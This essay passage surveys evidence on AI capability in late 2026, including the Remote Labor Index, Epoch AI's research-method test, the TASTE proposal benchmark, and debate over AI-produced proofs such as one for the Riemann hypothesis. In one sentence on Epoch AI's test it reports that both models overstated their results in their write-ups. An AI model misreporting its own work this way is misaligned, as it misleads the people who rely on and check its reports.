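The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests whether AI agents can do messier work, using real projects that clients had paid freelancers for. People compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's is at least as good. The best agent in the first test scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for GPT-6 Astra and an earlier Claude model.

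A score of 41.3 percent means the agent's work was worse than the professional's on nearly three projects in five. If clients can't tell in advance which projects those will be, they still have to inspect everything. But the score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, which makes a fixed limit near the first result unlikely.

### Inventing methods and judging ideas

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method for training AI. It compared their methods with a recent one that people had developed and that two of the models had never seen. These two models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2 percent, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

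Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the human method. Part of the difficulty must therefore have been making the method work rather than thinking of it. This makes the test weaker evidence that models lack originality, but it is still good evidence that they were poor at this kind of research.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could recognise good ideas by showing them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Guessing would score 50 percent on average, and with only 92 pairs it would do at least as well as the best model about 4 percent of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November, two scored near chance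 and one below it, so the models that were proving famous conjectures had apparently not become any better at judging research proposals.

Idrissi noticed that individual paragraphs of the models' mathematical writing look reasonable, but the text as a whole has no clear direction and the key point may be hidden in a passing phrase. He also saw little evidence that models can build a theory or choose which results to organise a paper around.

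In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast it affects society.

### Two explanations of the gap

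The scores in this table measure different things, so only the rough order means anything:

| Task | Best result | How one can check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Research calculations in physics | 49 of 50 correct | Work through the calculation |
| Freelance projects | 41.3 percent at least as good as a professional's | Ask people to judge the finished work |
| Inventing a training method | 15 percent of the human gain, without knowing the human method | Run expensive experiments |
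| Choosing the better research proposal | 60 percent, where guessing scores 50 | Ask experts, who don't always agree |

The models produced a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture when the web contained none. They did little better than chance at judging research proposals, even though the web is full of people discussing which research ideas are good. This is close to the opposite of what the strict form of the objection predicts, because models that could only rearrange familiar text should do best where similar text is plentiful.

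Scarce feedback explains the order better. Reward training needs many attempts that can be graded quickly and correctly. A program can check a formal proof in minutes or hours. It may take years to learn whether a research proposal was good, and most proposals are never carried out, so nobody finds out whether the rejected ones were better.

This explanation also doesn't easily account for Epoch AI's test, in which the models could measure how well each of their methods worked and still did badly. The likely reason is that when every attempt requires an expensive experiment, developers can't include millions of attempts in training, as they can with algebra. Verifiability would then be a matter of degree. Progress on the Remote Labor Index fits this, since people can judge a finished drawing or video even though no program can.

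A critic could also raise the grounding objection. Researchers may judge proposals by drawing on years of failed experiments that they never wrote up, so a model trained on text would lack the information it needs. This is more plausible than the claim that models can only recombine, and it overlaps with the feedback explanation, because in both cases something is missing from the training. One could distinguish the two by training a model on thousands of proposals and the results of carrying them out. If it still scored about 60 percent on new proposals, more feedback of that kind would not solve the problem.

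Yudkowsky expects that the methods behind the Riemann proof will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Understanding AI says this skill may not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and programming, so models could settle the hardest conjectures and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views differ mainly over how much of the world's work people can make testable, and less over what the models could do in late 2026.

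### Proofs without understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. The proxy worked well for a long time because someone who proved a hard theorem had usually learned why it was true and could explain it to others. A model can produce the proof without giving anyone that knowledge.

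The Riemann proof is an extreme example. Alpöge wrote that he was publishing a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician, called this "frankly completely outrageous". Conrad supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who has spent almost 12 years on a different proof without AI. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years.

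The medallists are concerned with whether people understand the mathematics, while Bender is concerned with whether the model does. Neither concern implies that a model will fail to prove the next conjecture. Idrissi, who shares many of the medallists' values, points out that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable, even if the proof explains nothing to him. An engineer who relies on a theorem may need to know only that it is true.

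The remaining doubt about mathematical ability, raised by Portegies, is whether models can create new concepts. Understanding AI quotes Tao as saying in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody yet knows whether the 17 million lines contain either. If mathematicians find a new concept there, they will still have to work out how much of it came from Claude and how much from Alpöge. If they find only a very long chain of known ideas, proving the Riemann hypothesis didn't require the new kind of thinking that people expected.
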